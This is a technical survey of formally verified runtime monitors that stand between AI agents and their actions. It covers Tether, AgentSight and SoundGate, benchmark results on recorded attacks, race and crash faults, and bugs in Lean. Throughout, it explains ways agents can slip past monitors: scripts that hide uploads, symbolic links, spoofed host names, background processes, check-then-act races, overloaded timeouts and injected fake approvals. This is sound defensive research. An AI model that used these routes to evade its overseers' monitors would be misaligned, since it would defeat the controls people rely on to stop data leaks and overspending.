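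Amazon's Strands Box narrows this gap by giving the agent a special shell that records which files each command reads and writes. However, other programs, such as the archiving tool tar, run without producing file events. The record of an upload also doesn't name the file sent, so a rule has to assume it was whichever file the same command read.

System calls show what every program, including a script, does to files and the network, but not why. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to tidy up code but follows a planted instruction and inserts a backdoor. A monitor of tool calls records that a script ran successfully, and a monitor of system calls records that a shell wrote to a file, but neither record looks suspicious.

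The tool AgentSight reads the agent's messages to and from the language model at the point where they are unencrypted, and collects process, file and network events from the operating system's kernel. It links the two by tracing which process started which, matching names, and looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response. A second language model then assesses the result. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9% (2.9% on average), so system-level observation need not be slow. But AgentSight only reports what has happened, and a link based on timing is a guess, so it is better suited to investigating incidents than to supplying events for a proved monitor.

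Monitoring tool calls is probably enough for an agent with a few narrow tools. An agent with a general shell needs a monitor that observes system calls, and perhaps a second one for rules that depend on what an action means.

### Several names for one file or host

A rule about `payroll.csv` has to apply whatever name the agent uses for the file. The agent could write `./payroll.csv`, give the full path from the root of the disk, or use a path that goes up a folder and back down. It could also create a symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another, and open that. If the mapping passes on the text the agent used and the monitor compares it with a list, most of these names will not match.

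The mapping therefore has to convert every name to one standard form before the monitor receives it. A similar problem arises with actions in VIGIL. According to Li and colleagues, the same file read may arrive as a shell command, a dedicated tool call or one field of a larger request, so VIGIL converts all three to a single type of event.

A hard link is harder to handle than a symbolic link because it gives the same stored data a second name with the same status as the first. Tether treats creating a hard link as a copy, so the new name gets the old name's label. It treats renaming as a copy followed by a deletion.

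Hosts also have several names. A system call that opens a connection contains a numerical IP address, but the request that follows can name any domain. If the mapping relied on that name alone, an agent could connect to paste.net's address undetected by writing "example.com" in the request. Tether reports one event for the address and another for each domain name. The policy must allow all of these events, so a false name cannot hide the real address. The operator presumably has to approve the addresses of permitted hosts too, or the monitor would block legitimate requests.

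### Missing events

A missing event can make the monitor allow a forbidden action or block a permitted one. If the mapping misses a read of payroll.csv, the one-bit monitor leaves b at 0 and allows the later send. If the mapping misses a user's approval, a monitor that requires approval blocks the approved action.

Rules often depend on something not having happened, so a complete record is essential. VIGIL treats its trace as closed, so an event missing from the trace counts as not having occurred. Li and colleagues point out that verdicts based on absence are sound only if the record is complete, and they assume that it is. The run with the archiving script shows that this assumption can fail.

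Even system-call tracing has gaps, and the safe response is to refuse what it cannot observe. On Linux, programs can move data without the ordinary calls for reading and writing, for example through shared memory or the io_uring interface. Tether blocks access to these methods because it cannot follow the data. It also stops tracing when the agent's command finishes, so a program left running in the background could act unobserved. To prevent this, Tether pauses such programs, and a policy can forbid them altogether.

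A monitor also needs more than a component's events to control it. Ferrando notes that a remote agent may report what it is doing while taking internal steps that the monitor cannot control, because those steps do not wait for a verdict. Whether every action waits depends on how the system is deployed.

### Assuming more data flow than occurred

System calls do not show how a program uses the data it reads. Suppose a script reads payroll.csv and then writes draft.txt. The new file might contain the salaries, the number of employees or the word "done", and the system calls could look much the same in each case. In general, no program can work out the exact flow of data from system calls alone.

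Tether's mapping therefore reports that data flowed from one file to another whenever a process read the first and later wrote the second. This is an over-approximation, because the reported flows include all the real ones that the mapping can trace and some that never happened.

The assumption is safe for rules that set an upper limit on a label. Let ℓ be the label draft.txt ought to have and ℓ′ the label of a file that did not really contribute to it. The mapping gives draft.txt the label ℓ ⊔ ℓ′, which is at least as restrictive as ℓ. If the rule allows an upload only up to the level Internal, then:

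if ℓ ⊔ ℓ′ ⊑ Internal, then ℓ ⊑ Internal

If the monitor allows an upload with the inflated label, it would also have allowed that upload with the correct one. However, the inflated label makes the monitor block some harmless uploads that it would otherwise have allowed. Of the two conditions given at the start, over-approximation preserves soundness but weakens transparency.

One rule in Tether's policy lets an agent that has read Sensitive data write to a file whose label is at least as restrictive. If the mapping gives the file a more restrictive label than it should have, the rule may permit a write that the correct label would have prevented. However, the restrictive label stays on the file, so the agent still cannot send it outside.

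Over-approximating permissions would be dangerous, because if the mapping reports approvals that nobody gave, the monitor will allow actions it should block. This happened when Kekatos and colleagues' script classified ordinary tools as approvals. A mapping should report a leak whenever one is possible, but it should report an approval only when someone has certainly given it.

### Tether's disposable copy of the file system

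A monitor that uses system calls can check a command only once it is running, when the damage may already be done. Tether solves this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It builds on the try system, which Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues designed to control the effects of software whose workings are unknown (*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, 2026).

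The copy takes little space because Tether uses an overlay. The command can read the real files, but its writes go to a separate scratch folder. If the command reads a file it has changed, it gets the changed version, while the real file stays as it was. A tracing program called strace records the command's system calls.

A scratch folder cannot undo a network request, so Tether sends all outgoing traffic through a local proxy, a program between the command and the network. The proxy holds each request and records its destination and, where it can read them, its contents. Tether infers the events up to that moment and checks them against the policy. The proxy then forwards or drops the request. This check must happen while the command is running, because the command may be waiting for a reply.

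Sistla and colleagues divide the inference of events into four stages.

1. Tether works out which process started which, and follows the pipes and redirections that connect them. It also records changes of privilege, such as the use of sudo.
2. It keeps a set of source files for each process. Reading a file adds it to the set, and the set passes on to any process that receives the data. When a process writes a file, the mapping reports a write, a copy or a concatenation, depending on whether the set contains no files, one file or several. When a process prints to the screen, the mapping reports that the agent has read every file in the set, because the output goes back to the language model.
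3. It combines the network calls with the proxy's records. If a process that has read files sends data, the mapping reports an upload of each of those files. If it has read none, the mapping reports a plain send. It also distinguishes between replies that go into a file and replies that go to the agent.
4. It removes routine events, such as the files every program reads when it starts, and groups reads of standard system folders. It keeps any that involve a modified file.

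The second stage must distinguish overwriting a file from appending to it, or it could lower a label by mistake. In Tether's policy language, copying a file replaces the destination's label with the source's, which is right if the copy also replaces the contents. But suppose the agent appends notes.txt, which is public, to payroll.csv. If the mapping reported a copy, payroll.csv would be labeled public while still containing every salary. The mapping therefore reports a concatenation whenever the old contents survive, and counts the destination as one of the sources.

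With payroll.csv labelled Sensitive, a version of report.py that also saves a draft would go through the stages like this:

| What the script does | What the mapping infers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python reads report.py, and the script reads payroll.csv | Both files join the process's source set | No verdict yet |
| It writes draft.txt | Concatenation of both files into draft.txt | Allowed, and draft.txt becomes Sensitive |
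| It posts data to paste.net | Upload of both files to paste.net | Denied because of payroll.csv |

The proxy drops the request and Tether discards the scratch folder, so draft.txt never reaches the real file system. If the policy had allowed every event, Tether would have copied the changes there without running the command again. A script that behaved well the first time could behave badly on a second run.

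Discarding the folder does not undo a request the proxy has already forwarded. If a script sends a harmless message and then tries to change a protected file, the change is discarded but the message has already been sent. This does not break a rule about sending, because the policy allowed the message when the proxy released it, but an outside service could be left waiting for a change that never happened.

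### Comparing inferred events with known ones

Tether's proofs about its policy start from the inferred events, so Sistla and colleagues had to test the mapping from actions to events separately. They fuzzed it with a generator that specifies the correct events in advance.

Each test begins with a graph of data flows. For example, data might go from payroll.csv to tmp.csv, then to report.txt, then to paste.net. The test program converts this graph directly into two copies and an upload, gives them to the monitor, and records the verdict and the final labels.

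It also turns the graph into a real shell script, choosing a random method for each step. One copy operation might use a chain of `cat` commands, and another might use a system call that moves data inside the kernel. The script runs in the sandbox, the mapping infers events from it, and the monitor checks those events under the same policy and starting labels. If the two verdicts or the two sets of labels differ, the mapping is probably wrong. The error is dangerous if an inferred label is less restrictive than it should be.

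This is differential testing with the generator as the standard, so nobody has to work out afterwards what a complicated script did. The policy must contain a rule that depends on the labels, because a policy that allowed everything would always produce matching verdicts. The method cannot test ways of moving data that the generator leaves out.

The researchers also tested Tether against an agent instructed to get past it. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions, as the researchers found and repaired faults in the tracing. These tests covered only actions that Tether was designed to model, and a more capable attacker might still succeed. But each repair permanently removed a specific fault, which is harder to do with a language model judge.

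### Results on recorded attacks

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, with 88 main tasks and four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena covers software engineering in 10 realistic environments, with more than 340 main tasks and 81 harmful side tasks. The agent does only the main task in a benign run and also attempts a side task in an attack.

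The researchers rebuilt each environment in the sandbox and replayed the commands one at a time. They used the same 24 rules throughout, but set the file labels and the lists of permitted paths and hosts for each task. They based these settings on the description of the main task and used no information about the side task.

For comparison, an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode ran on the same recordings, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. One configuration used the default rules. The other also gave the judge Tether's policy, the settings for the task and a short explanation of the policy language.

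| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest (of 199) | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena (of 145) | Benign runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest (of 218) | Benign runs blocked, LinuxArena (of 1,372) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 (100%) | 145 (100%) | 5 (2.3%) | 69 (5.0%) |
| Judge, default rules | 173 (86.9%) | 142 (97.9%) | 77 (35.3%) | 78 (5.7%) |
| Judge with Tether's policy | 164 (82.4%) | 143 (98.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 23 (1.7%) |

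In total, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 benign runs (4.7%). The default judge blocked 315 attacks (91.6%) and 155 benign runs (9.7%). With the policy, the judge blocked 307 attacks (89.2%) and 55 benign runs (3.5%), fewer than Tether did.

Most of the default judge's false alarms were about file edits that the main task explicitly allowed. The judge with the policy was inconsistent about hosts not on the list and let some requests through. Its verdict on the same run could also change between attempts.

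Neither configuration detected attacks hidden inside scripts, partly because the judge received the command text, while Tether used system calls. The experiment therefore varies both the detection method (rules or a language model) and the point of observation. A judge that received Tether's inferred events might have done much better, but the researchers did not test this.

Tether's 74 false alarms had three causes. In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected file, such as the machine's list of user accounts, that the task had not asked it to change. In seven, it contacted a host that the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag these runs, and that it could ask the user instead of refusing. The other 17 came from over-approximation. For example, a command that searches every file on the disk for a word also opens the secret ones, and Tether has to treat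 them as read by the agent.

### Attacks outside the 344

The perfect score applies only to attacks that Tether can model. The researchers first excluded runs that they could not replay from start to finish or that needed outside services they could not imitate. They described the remaining runs as "in scope" only if every action ran in the foreground, could be traced, and had a meaning that Tether represents.

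Some of the excluded attacks break no rule about files, hosts or privileges. An agent with permission to edit a program can add a harmful line to it, and the system calls will resemble those of a normal edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require judging the content, so no formal monitor could handle them without help. A language model judge could detect some of these, so a comparison limited to Tether's scope leaves out the attacks where the judge has the advantage.

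Other runs involve databases or background processes. A stricter policy that forbids both would let Tether intercept a further 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. The in-scope runs make up about 36% of the first benchmark and only 6% of the second if each pair of percentages refers to the same total, which is not entirely clear from the paper. The stricter policy would also stop agents from using databases for honest work, which many software tasks require.

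The results probably also look better than they should because the policy was revised using recorded runs from the same benchmarks. Leaving the side tasks out of each task's settings was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove this overlap. Tether could well raise more false alarms on tasks that weren't used to develop its rules. A fair test would fix the policy first and then run it on a benchmark that wasn't used to write it.

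Even within its scope, 344 successes out of 344 do not establish a miss rate of zero. The 3/n bound gives:

3/344 ≈ 0.9%

So a monitor that misses nearly one attack in a hundred could reasonably have produced this result. The bound also assumes that the attacks are independent, but the two benchmarks contain only 85 side tasks in total, and the 199 attacks in MonitoringBenchHonest share just four side tasks. If we treat each side task, rather than each attack, as independent, the bound rises to about 3.5%. Neither bound applies to an attacker who studies Tether and chooses a method that its mapping gets wrong.

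### One attack in a thousand runs

The benchmarks contain roughly one attack for every five benign runs. In normal use attacks are probably far rarer, and this changes what a block means. Suppose one run in 1,000 is an attack, and that Tether performs as it did in the experiment. In 1,000 runs, it would block:

- 1 × 344/344 = 1 attack
- 999 × 74/1,590 ≈ 46.5 benign runs

Only one of these 47.5 blocked runs is an attack, so about 1 block in 48 is real. The same calculation for the judge gives:

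| Monitor | Attacks blocked per 1,000 runs | Benign runs blocked per 1,000 runs | Share of blocks that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 1.00 | 46.5 | 1 in 48 |
| Judge, default rules | 0.92 | 97.4 | 1 in 107 |
| Judge with Tether's policy | 0.89 | 34.6 | 1 in 40 |

By this measure, the judge with the policy does slightly better than Tether, although it misses about one attack in nine. If only one run in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 in 466 of Tether's blocks would stop an actual attack.

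Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that most of the actions blocked in deployment will be harmless. This matters most if a person reviews each block. Someone who has approved 47 harmless actions in a row is likely to approve the next one too, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw even without such a streak. Automatic refusal avoids reviewer fatigue, but at these rates it would interrupt nearly one harmless run in 20.

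Better settings could reduce false alarms more than better tracing. If operators declared in advance the protected files and hosts behind 57 of the 74 false alarms, 17 would remain, and about 1 in 12 blocks would stop an attack. But each exception gives an attacker more opportunities. Tether's policy limits that risk for protected files by letting a task mark a file as editable only while the agent has read nothing sensitive or untrusted.

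## Deploying the monitor so that no action avoids it

An event mapping can describe an action correctly only if the action reaches it. Complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is the condition that every action with an outside effect passes through the monitor. Their containment theorem assumes this condition, so whoever deploys the monitor has to ensure that it holds on the machine they are using.

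Moon and Varshney list what could make the condition false: Python code that calls the system directly, libraries in other languages, open access to files or the network, actions that run at the same time, and faults in the runtime, kernel or hardware.

### Closing every other route

*Stop Means Stop* presents SoundGate, a small Rust program that runs outside the agent's framework. Each tool must request a release from this gate before it acts. The paper compares several ways to enforce this.

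| Method | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool | Every tool that a developer wrapped | Any tool that a developer forgot |
| A program that scans the code for unwrapped calls | Direct calls to known functions | Calls chosen at run time, and the insides of other people's libraries |
| A private network in which only the gate is reachable | All network traffic from the tool | Files, local connections and shared memory |
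| A kernel filter on network calls | Connections and messages to any address except the gate's | Files, local connections and shared memory |
| Kernel limits on system calls and file writes | Files, local connections and shared memory | Flaws in the kernel itself |

The first two methods rely on developers. If someone forgets to wrap a payment tool, its payments go through unchecked and nobody notices. On a machine where only the gate is reachable, the same tool fails with an error the first time it runs, so the developer finds the omission.

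The monitor also needs its own process and user account. If the agent's scripts ran under the monitor's account, one of them could set the bit b back to 0, edit the policy or kill the monitor. A separate account that the agent has no rights to meets Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof, to the extent that the operating system enforces the separation.

Keeping credentials away from the agent gives further protection. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, only a component called the Airlock may use the service provider's credentials, so an agent that found another route to the provider would still lack the credentials to use it. Withholding credentials does not stop the agent from leaking the payroll file to paste.net, which accepts text from anyone; preventing that requires a closed network.

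A closed network usually needs one exception, because a real agent has to reach its language model's provider. The tests in *Stop Means Stop* used scripted plans, so they could run with no outside connection. A real agent sends the provider whatever it reads, so the operator should route this traffic through the monitor too and decide explicitly whether the provider counts as an approved host.

*Kairos* places the monitor on the host machine, outside the isolated environment in which the agent runs. All input and output passes through the host, so coverage doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. The monitor still has to interpret that traffic, which is the event-mapping problem again.

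### Testing for bypasses

Engineers can test mediation by listing every route from the agent to the outside and trying each one, but the list is easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts agents' tool calls under the control of an operating-system kernel, first claimed that all 123 routes were mediated, then withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test program found 59 routes, 43 of them mediated. Mediation holds for tool calls and for the functions that the host offers to agents, but six routes through system calls are known to lack a check.

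A bypass test also needs controls, because an attempt might fail for reasons unrelated to confinement. In *Stop Means Stop*, a stand-in tool that bypassed the gate tried to write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory. Each attempt succeeded without confinement and failed with it, while a request through the gate still worked. To check that the kernel was enforcing the limits on file writes, the test first forbade all writes and confirmed that a write failed.

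The boundary's configuration needs its own tests, because one wrong network rule can let actions bypass the monitor without changing anything the proofs cover.

### Changes between the check and the action

A monitor checks an action slightly before the tool performs it, and conditions can change in between. For example, the monitor could check an upload of report.txt and find that the file is public, but a background script could then replace its contents with the payroll before the upload tool opens it. A similar problem arises if the monitor checks connections only when they open. A script could connect to paste.net while b is 0, read payroll.csv, and send it over the open connection.

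The induction for the one-bit monitor misses both leaks because it treats checking and acting as one step. Many descriptions of monitors do the same. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends a tool call, computes the resulting state, and then either blocks the call or lets it run and adopts the new state. This is correct if nothing else changes in the meantime.

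To cover the fault, the formal model needs separate steps for the check and the action, with a step between them in which other programs may change anything they have access to. The soundness proof will then fail until the design guarantees that what the monitor checked is still true when the action runs. The monitor could copy report.txt, check the copy, and give the tool only that copy. For connections, it could check every message, or close all connections to unapproved hosts as soon as b becomes 1.

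In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested weaker remedies on 66 tasks in which an agent checks something and uses it later. They rewrote prompts, watched for changes in the checked data, and merged tools so that the check and the use happened in one call. Together these measures reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work that found exploitable cases of the same vulnerability in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

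### Two payments against one budget

Suppose an agent may spend at most 500 euros in total. The monitor stores the amount spent so far, *s*, and allows a payment of *a* euros if *s* + *a* ≤ 500. After the payment, it updates *s* to the new total. The agent requests two payments of 300 euros at the same moment.

| Step | What happens | Stored s | Really spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check for payment A reads s = 0 and allows 300 | 0 | 0 |
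| 2 | The check for payment B reads s = 0 and allows 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A goes through, and the monitor stores 0 + 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | B goes through, and the monitor stores 0 + 300 | 300 | 600 |

The agent has overspent by 100 euros, and the monitor's record is also wrong, so the monitor would allow another 200 euros, for a total of 800.

A model that handles one payment at a time can prove that s never exceeds 500, and the proof would be valid. To expose the fault, the model has to allow several requests in progress at once, with their steps in any order. The usual repair is to reserve money before paying it. Let r be the total reserved. In one indivisible step, the monitor does the following:

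if r + a ≤ 500, add a to r and release the payment; otherwise refuse it

Payment A raises r to 300. Payment B would raise it to 600, so the monitor refuses it, whichever order the requests arrive in. The invariant is:

total charged ≤ r ≤ 500

The second inequality holds because the monitor tests it before every increase. The first holds if every charge has an earlier reservation at least as large. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves a result of this kind under two stated conditions. The monitor must reserve at least the limit written into each payment instruction, and the provider must never charge more than that limit. People can verify the monitor's condition but have to take the provider's on trust. If the provider may exceed a limit by some tolerance, the monitor must reserve the tolerance as well. With a tolerance of five euros, the monitor would reserve 305 euros for each payment of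 300.

When a payment fails, *Agent libOS* (2026) returns the reserved amount only if the operation certainly never started. If the connection drops and nobody can tell whether the payment went through, the system counts the full amount as spent unless a better measurement is available. The agent might then have only 200 euros left after paying nothing, but it cannot exceed its limit.

This fault occurs in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets for language-model use, and links 11 catalogue entries to several sub-agents drawing on one budget. The count of 11 is uncertain because two people who sorted the cases by cause agreed only moderately. In Khan's experiment, sub-agents overspent in all 30 runs without a lock on the shared budget, and in none with a correctly locked counter. Khan also wrote a Rust version in which the compiler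 rejects code that uses the same budget twice, so a programmer cannot forget the precaution within that code.

### Pauses, timeouts and cancelled runs

Most agent frameworks can pause a run for human approval. Actions may still run during the pause, although people tend to assume that nothing happens. *Stop Means Stop* tested this in six frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Five of them can ask for approval before an action. In all five, if the agent started two actions together and only one needed approval, the other ran during the pause, so a person who then rejected the plan was too late to stop it.

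The paper also reports tests of 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. With live language models on tasks written to provoke the problem, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during the pause. On the more natural tasks of τ-bench, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

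If the framework waits two seconds for the monitor's answer and then allows the action if none arrives, anyone who can overload the monitor can get past it. The framework has to refuse the action instead. Engineers can test this by stopping the monitor or delaying its answers past the timeout, and confirming that no action goes through.

The other fault is that an action can finish after it has timed out or been cancelled. Suppose a payment of 300 euros takes too long, so the framework reports a timeout and the agent tries again. The first attempt is still running, and both payments go through. In three of the six frameworks, an action could finish after the framework or its host program had reported a timeout. One of the others, the OpenAI Agents SDK, avoids this problem by refusing to attach a timeout to a tool that it cannot interrupt. Cancellation was worse, because in every framework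 at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the run had supposedly ended.

SoundGate handles these cases by giving each action an identity, made up of the run it belongs to and a key such as "refund for order 1042". When a tool asks for a release, the gate goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
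3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The second payment attempt fails at the second check, so the customer pays once. This works only if a retry uses the same key as the original, because the gate cannot detect a duplicate that has a new key. If two different payments share a key, the gate refuses a legitimate payment, which someone will notice. The gate cannot recall an action that it has already released, so cancelling a run stops only later requests.

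A formal model that covers these faults must let the caller give up at any moment and let the abandoned action finish later. People then prove the properties for every order of events. Work on SoundGate's proofs and model checking exposed two defects. In one, an action held for one run could overwrite an action held for another run that used the same key. Protection of this kind adds little run-time overhead. On τ-bench, the gate added about a millisecond per change and refused no legitimate action.

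### A restart that loses the history

Suppose the monitor crashes after the agent has read payroll.csv. It restarts with b = 0, while the agent still has the salaries in its working memory and can now send them to paste.net. The induction starts from b = 0 and an empty trace, but after the restart the trace already contains the read of payroll.csv.

The monitor therefore has to save its state on disk, and the safe order is to record a read before releasing it. If the monitor crashes between those two steps, the record contains a read that never happened, and the monitor will block some harmless messages. In the reverse order, a crash would leave no record of a read that had happened. The 500-euro budget needs the same order, because a missing reservation would let the agent exceed the limit, while an unnecessary one only reduces what it can spend.

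If the saved state is damaged or missing, the monitor can start with b = 1, which keeps it sound but makes it stricter than necessary. Restoring an old backup is more dangerous, because the record looks valid but omits recent events.

In the formal model, a crash is a step that can happen at any point. It erases the monitor's memory but keeps whatever is on disk. The proof must show that the recovery procedure restores the invariant, even if the crash interrupted the last entry in the log. SoundGate's second defect involved crash recovery. The program periodically shortens its log, and it performed the steps in the wrong order.

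### Updates after the proof

Changing the policy during a run can break the invariant even if the code is correct. Suppose the operator adds plans.doc to the set of secret files after the agent has read it. Under the new policy b should be 1, but it is still 0. If the monitor has kept a list of the files the agent read, it can recalculate b. If it has kept only the bit, it should set b to 1. The model needs a step that replaces one policy with another, and the proof has to show that the new policy's invariant holds after that step.

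Changes to tools are harder to notice. Suppose a new version of an email tool adds a field for blind copies, but the event mapping creates send events only from the "to" field. Every proof still passes, and the agent can send the payroll to a hidden recipient. A mapping that refuses any call with an unfamiliar field would prevent this. Changes at an outside company can have the same effect. Khan's budget limits rely on estimates of token counts, which may be too low if a provider changes how it splits text into tokens. Khan advises operators to record the version they rely on.

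A release procedure can decide from the kind of change which evidence has to be renewed.

| What changed | Proofs to rerun | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Safety of the new policy, and the switch from the old one | Example traces, and a solver's comparison with the old policy |
| The monitor's code | All proofs about the code or its model | Differential tests, simultaneous requests, and crashes at each step |
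| A tool or the agent framework | None, if the events keep their meaning | Event mapping, bypasses, timeouts and cancellation |
| The operating system, network or accounts | None | Bypasses, in the configuration that will run |

The last two rows are the risky ones, because the proof assistant won't report an error when a tool or a network setting changes. The tests should run on the exact program and configuration that the company will deploy. When it starts, the monitor can compare checksums of its code, policy and tool descriptions with those of the tested versions, and exit if they differ. Many of these tests take little compute to repeat. The pause, timeout and cancellation tests in *Stop Means Stop*, for example, don't need a language model.

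### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Some assumptions can fail between releases, so a program has to check them during operation. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a way to derive such checks from a safety proof for software-controlled machines. Its running example is a water tank that must not overflow.

Let x be the water level, m the maximum level, f the net inflow, and ε the longest time between two decisions by the controller. In the model, the controller may choose any inflow up to (m − x)/ε. The level then rises by at most m − x before the next decision, so it never exceeds m. The proof applies to a real tank only if the water behaves as the model predicts.

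An obvious check is whether x ≤ m, but when that fails the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex generates three earlier checks.

- The controller monitor tests each decision before it takes effect, here whether f ≤ (m − x)/ε. If the test fails, a default action with a safety proof replaces the decision.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements with the model. After t seconds, the new level should be the old level plus f × t, within some slack, and t should be at most ε. A leak or a stuck valve makes this test fail.
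- The prediction monitor tests whether the next step would be safe even if reality departed from the model by a stated amount.

With made-up numbers, suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 95, and the controller decides every 10 seconds. The controller monitor allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve lets in 0.7, the level reaches 102, and the model monitor detects the fault too late. If the engineers assume that the inflow can be wrong by up to 0.2, the prediction monitor lets the controller request at most 0.3. The real inflow is then at most 0.5, so the tank does not overflow. Mitsch and Platzer stress that no guarantee is possible unless something limits how far reality can depart from the model.

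ModelPlex derives the checks by proof. It starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. A theorem prover reduces that statement to arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not reveal the whole state.

An operator could apply the same idea to the agent with the 500-euro budget. The bank's record of payments is independent of the monitor, and every payment in it should match a release. A payment without one shows that the agent has found a way around the monitor, and the operator can suspend the agent. By then the money has gone, so the operator also needs to limit the possible loss, for example with a prepaid card that holds only 500 euros.

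Other guarantees depend on what a monitor receives as input. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, extends Lola, a language for writing monitors that the German Aerospace Center uses on unmanned aircraft. Someone writing a monitor can state assumptions about its inputs and assertions about its outputs, and an SMT solver checks that the assertions follow. In one example, the monitor must never trigger two emergency procedures at once, such as opening the parachute and climbing for another landing attempt. The proof assumes that the aircraft never leaves its permitted area while landing, so the guarantee no longer applies if it does.

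The researchers added such statements to ten specifications that engineers had tested and considered correct. The solver exposed errors in several of them. For example, a fuel monitor calculated the fuel used instead of the fuel remaining.

Baumeister and colleagues also translate the assumptions into checks that run with the monitor. When an input violates an assumption, the program starts testing the affected assertions directly, and stops once the violation can no longer influence them. Compared with testing every assertion at every step, this took up to 64% less time when no assumption failed and up to 34% more when every input violated its assumption.

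VeriMon assumes that time stamps never decrease. A short program could check this by comparing each event's time with the previous one, and block further actions if the clock went backwards. Testing the assertions directly would be less useful for an agent, because a violated assertion may mean that the payroll has already been sent. If an assumption fails, it is therefore safer to stop releasing actions until someone has found the cause.

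## Judging a claim that a monitor is formally verified

People who have to approve a monitor often get only a short claim, such as "formally verified in Lean", and must decide how much to rely on it. Reports of faults in other verified systems help, because most of those faults were in the same few places.

### Faults found in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three server programs with machine-checked proofs. Each follows a protocol to keep copies of the same data consistent across several machines. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and running tests.

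| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool that could accept incorrect programs |
| Interface with the network, disk and runtime | 11 | A server that lost data if it crashed while saving |

The developers had fixed six of the 16 bugs when the study appeared. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols themselves and found none. Three research prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified software fails. But the bugs were concentrated in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, which a reviewer can read closely.

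Several of these bugs could easily occur in a monitor. Verdi used line breaks and spaces to separate commands but also accepted them inside a command's arguments, so a client could hide a second command in the first. If a payroll monitor received its events as lines of text, an agent could put a line break and a fake approval in a file name. Whenever Verdi failed to open its saved-state file, it also started as if no state had been saved, even if the machine was only briefly short of memory. A monitor with this bug could restart with b = 0 after the agent had read payroll.csv.

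Yang and colleagues got a similar result in 2011 when they tested CompCert, the verified C compiler. According to the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

The post, from April 2026, is about lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack the rest. More than 105 million test runs exposed two problems, but no memory faults in lean-zip's own code.

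The first was in the part that reads archives, which had no theorems. It accepted the file size stated in the archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory. The second was in Lean's runtime, which reserved 24 + n bytes to store n bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, much like the payroll monitor's 8-bit counter, and the program could then write past the end of the reserved memory. Lean's developers fixed this within days, in the release described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)*.

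### False proofs that Lean accepted

The faults found in Lean later in 2026 were more serious for anyone who relies on its proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. According to its definition, the function should return an empty string when asked for one byte at an enormous position, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

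This kind of mismatch matters for a monitor that runs as compiled Lean code, even if nobody uses it to fake a proof. A theorem about how the monitor extracts a host name would be true of the Lean definition, but the running program would do something else.

Other faults were in Lean's kernel, which checks every proof. In July, Ramana Kumar found a way to make it accept a proof of any statement. The attack requires a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean while it builds a project. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) reproduced the attack with a proof that 0 = 1. Lean's list of axioms for this proof was empty, so the usual check for hidden assumptions found nothing.

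The attack also worked against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. An independent checker called nanoda accepted Kumar's proof as well. Brossard takes this as evidence that a second checker was not enough. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* gives a more precise explanation, which is that nanoda did not have the same bug and Kumar had exploited a separate one. The developers of both programs have since fixed them. (Brossard's advisory of 2 August states that no stable release contained Lean's fix, but the release notes date the repaired version to 28 July.)

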